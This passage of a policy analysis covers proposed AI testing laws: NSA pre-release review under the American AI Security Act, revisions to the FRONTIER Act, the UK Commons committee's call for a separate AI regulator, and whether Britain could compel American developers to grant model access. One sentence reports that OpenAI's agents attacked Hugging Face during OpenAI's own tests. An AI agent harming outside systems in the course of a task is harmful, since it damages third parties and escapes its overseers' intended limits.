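Unlike the FRONTIER Act, whose auditors and verifiers would be private organisations, the American AI Security Act would give government testers access to unreleased models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do so again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

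The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually 30 days. They may then complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court.

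This default rule stops a slow agency from holding up a model indefinitely, which is the industry's most reasonable fear about compulsory tests. It also makes the protection that tests offer depend on the agency's staffing. If three developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA could properly test only one, the other two could go on sale without a finished review.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The need for clearances is probably also why he chose the NSA over CAISI. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make the Department of Energy responsible for compulsory tests and give it 90 days to start them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by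 NIST. If Congress made testing compulsory, CAISI could have less to do than it does now.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

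The FRONTIER Act will probably return in a stricter form. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

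Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an outlook by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

Codifying CAISI looks like the easiest step, because the bill had unanimous support in committee and imposes no requirements on companies. Compulsory testing would need either many Republican votes or a change of mind by Trump, whose June order disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. But incidents in 2026 have already changed some minds. Cantwell, whose bill relies entirely on voluntarily provided information, has also written a framework that would require developers to report safety incidents promptly.

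### A separate regulator for Britain

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October 2026. MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four developers, then UK AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and each judges its own models.

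The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and listed ten things that Britain lacks, which the Society for Computers and Law summarises:

- definitions of unacceptable harm and of how much risk is acceptable
- a statutory power to get access to models
- independent checks of developers' safety claims
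- enough control over training, testing, internal use and containment
- compulsory safety assessments, open to outside scrutiny, before the release of high-risk systems
- compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
- a power to restrict or halt unsafe development and release
- enough safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse
- adequate rules on liability and redress
- enough protection for whistleblowers

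UK AISI could do technical work on several of these, but the committee does not want it to enforce anything. A new regulator could require independent checks, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts, because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would give ministers the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting rules.

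The committee's reasoning is mainly about accountability. If one body tested the models, set the limits and punished companies for crossing them, outsiders would find it hard to tell a scientific finding from a political choice. With a separate regulator, a developer could challenge an order in court without making the institute's researchers the target of the case, and the researchers could report an unwelcome result without having to defend a ban.

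Candour is another reason to keep the institute and the regulator separate, as experience in aviation suggests, but separation alone does not make it safe for a company to confide in the institute. Developers would treat UK AISI's researchers as the regulator's inspectors if the institute had to pass everything on, but if it could pass nothing on, the regulator might approve a model that the institute knew to be dangerous. A British bill would therefore need a rule on what the institute can share. It could protect what a developer volunteers while letting the regulator use the results of the institute's own tests. Obernolte's bill leaves that distinction unclear.

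Separating testing from regulation also has drawbacks. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and a new regulator would compete for them with UK AISI and the companies. Without them, it would have powers it could not use sensibly, much like South Korea's ministry with its handful of evaluators. If it borrowed the institute's staff, the separation would be mostly formal. The decision-maker may also ignore the tester, as seems to have happened to CAISI in June.

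In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls instead for a single AI regulator and a law covering the whole supply chain. The regulator would deal with biased hiring tools as well as frontier models. It would have to persuade existing regulators that they need help. The data-protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

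The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. Burnham's statement of 30 November covered some of the same ground but was not a formal reply. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants countries to agree that humans must stay in control of AI, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good. He hopes to secure this agreement as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

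The committee had also asked for international objectives, but warned ministers not to delay safeguards at home while seeking an agreement. The committee's list also includes two of Burnham's points, incident reporting and independent checks. Parliament could enact both for companies operating in Britain without waiting for a summit.

### Could a British duty reach an American developer?

Giving UK AISI a statute without powers would have made no difference to the White House's request in September 2026 that developers hold models back, because nobody was trying to close the institute. Codifying CAISI would hardly have helped either. Obernolte's bill would let the centre share information and exchange staff with friendly institutes, but it would not stop the White House from making such a request. The American AI Security Act would require that American officials see each model first, and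 would give Britain no right to see it.

A British duty of access would do more. Parliament can impose duties on foreign companies that serve people in Britain, as it did in the Online Safety Act, but enforcing them is harder. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under that Act. 4chan, which has no office in Britain, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A duty would be easier to enforce against OpenAI and Anthropic because they have offices, staff and paying customers in Britain.

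Much would depend on what triggers the duty, and the simplest trigger is a release in Britain. ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* describes an American bill that used the American equivalent, covering only models "accessible to users in the United States". A similar British law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. It could have covered the models that Anthropic and OpenAI made generally available on 22 September, if they were on sale in Britain. The companies would then have had to show those models to UK AISI, delay the British launch or break the law.

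Parliament could instead place the duty on the company, requiring any developer that does business in Britain to show UK AISI all its frontier models, wherever it sells them. Such a law would formally have covered Mythos 5.1, and it would also have given Anthropic a legal reason to decline the White House's request.

But American officials could replace the request with an order. The Department of Commerce did this to Anthropic in June, when it relied on disputed authority and threatened criminal penalties. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would almost certainly obey the United States, which can imprison its executives and shut down most of its business. Britain could then fine the company or suspend its services, but a suspension would also harm the British firms and public bodies that use them.

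An earlier dispute suggests how much leverage a government gets from controlling access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Within about a month OpenAI had made enough changes for the service to return. Italy is a far smaller market than the United States, but OpenAI wanted it, and the American government did not intervene.

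Britain had less success with Apple. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered the company to provide a way into its users' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers instead. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. The British government gave way, at least on the order's original scope, even though its order was legally binding and Apple had a large business in the country.

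A British access duty would therefore probably work best against a developer that was merely reluctant. It might help against an informal request from Washington but would do little against a formal order. In July, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* drew a broader lesson from the American restrictions on AI models, warning that Britain risked having its access to critical technologies cut off "at the whim of its partners" and calling for a realistic plan to build more of its own. That would take many years, and a duty of access would be easier to put in place.

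### The case for keeping access voluntary

Britain might not be able to enforce a legal duty to give UK AISI access, which is an argument for leaving the current system alone. If Parliament passed such a duty and the American government took offence, UK AISI could lose the cooperation it has now and gain a right it could not enforce. Ministers have to weigh the current arrangement, which works fairly well but may fail, against a legal one that may not work when they need it.

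A legal duty might also make developers less helpful, since they could do the minimum and leave the rest to their lawyers. A statute cannot compel informal help, such as an engineer taking a call at the weekend.

Compulsory testing could also be slower. Under the American AI Security Act, the Department of Commerce would have to write regulations before anyone tested a model, and companies could challenge those regulations in court. Even Obernolte's voluntary scheme gives CAISI 180 days to define which systems the scheme covers. Under the present agreements, an institute and a developer can start testing as soon as both are ready, and the developer can release the model the day testing ends. A fixed review period might delay a useful model, or a fix for a dangerous one, by 30 or 60 days.

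Ministers also object more generally that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that this applies to the "vast majority" of AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament. The approach makes sense for a program that screens job applicants, because the employer decides how to use it and an existing regulator can check. It fits frontier models badly because they can cause harm before they have any customers. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development for this sort of reason.

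Some AI companies are asking for laws, which weakens the argument that laws would make companies less willing to talk to testers. OpenAI's blueprint would keep the main duties in the state laws and extend them nationwide. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, IBTimes UK reported. These companies may want rules that suit them or that burden their competitors more, but a developer that publicly asks for compulsory testing can hardly claim that it would stop them from cooperating.

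A short statute could preserve much of what the voluntary system does well. Parliament could let UK AISI keep making agreements with developers, and allow the regulator to demand access only when a developer refused or broke one. The engineers would still talk to each other, and most tests would start as quickly as they do now. The law would also have to define refusal, which ministers have so far avoided doing. If Anthropic withheld another model at the White House's request, the regulator would at least have to demand a reason. Anthropic never gave UK AISI a reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.
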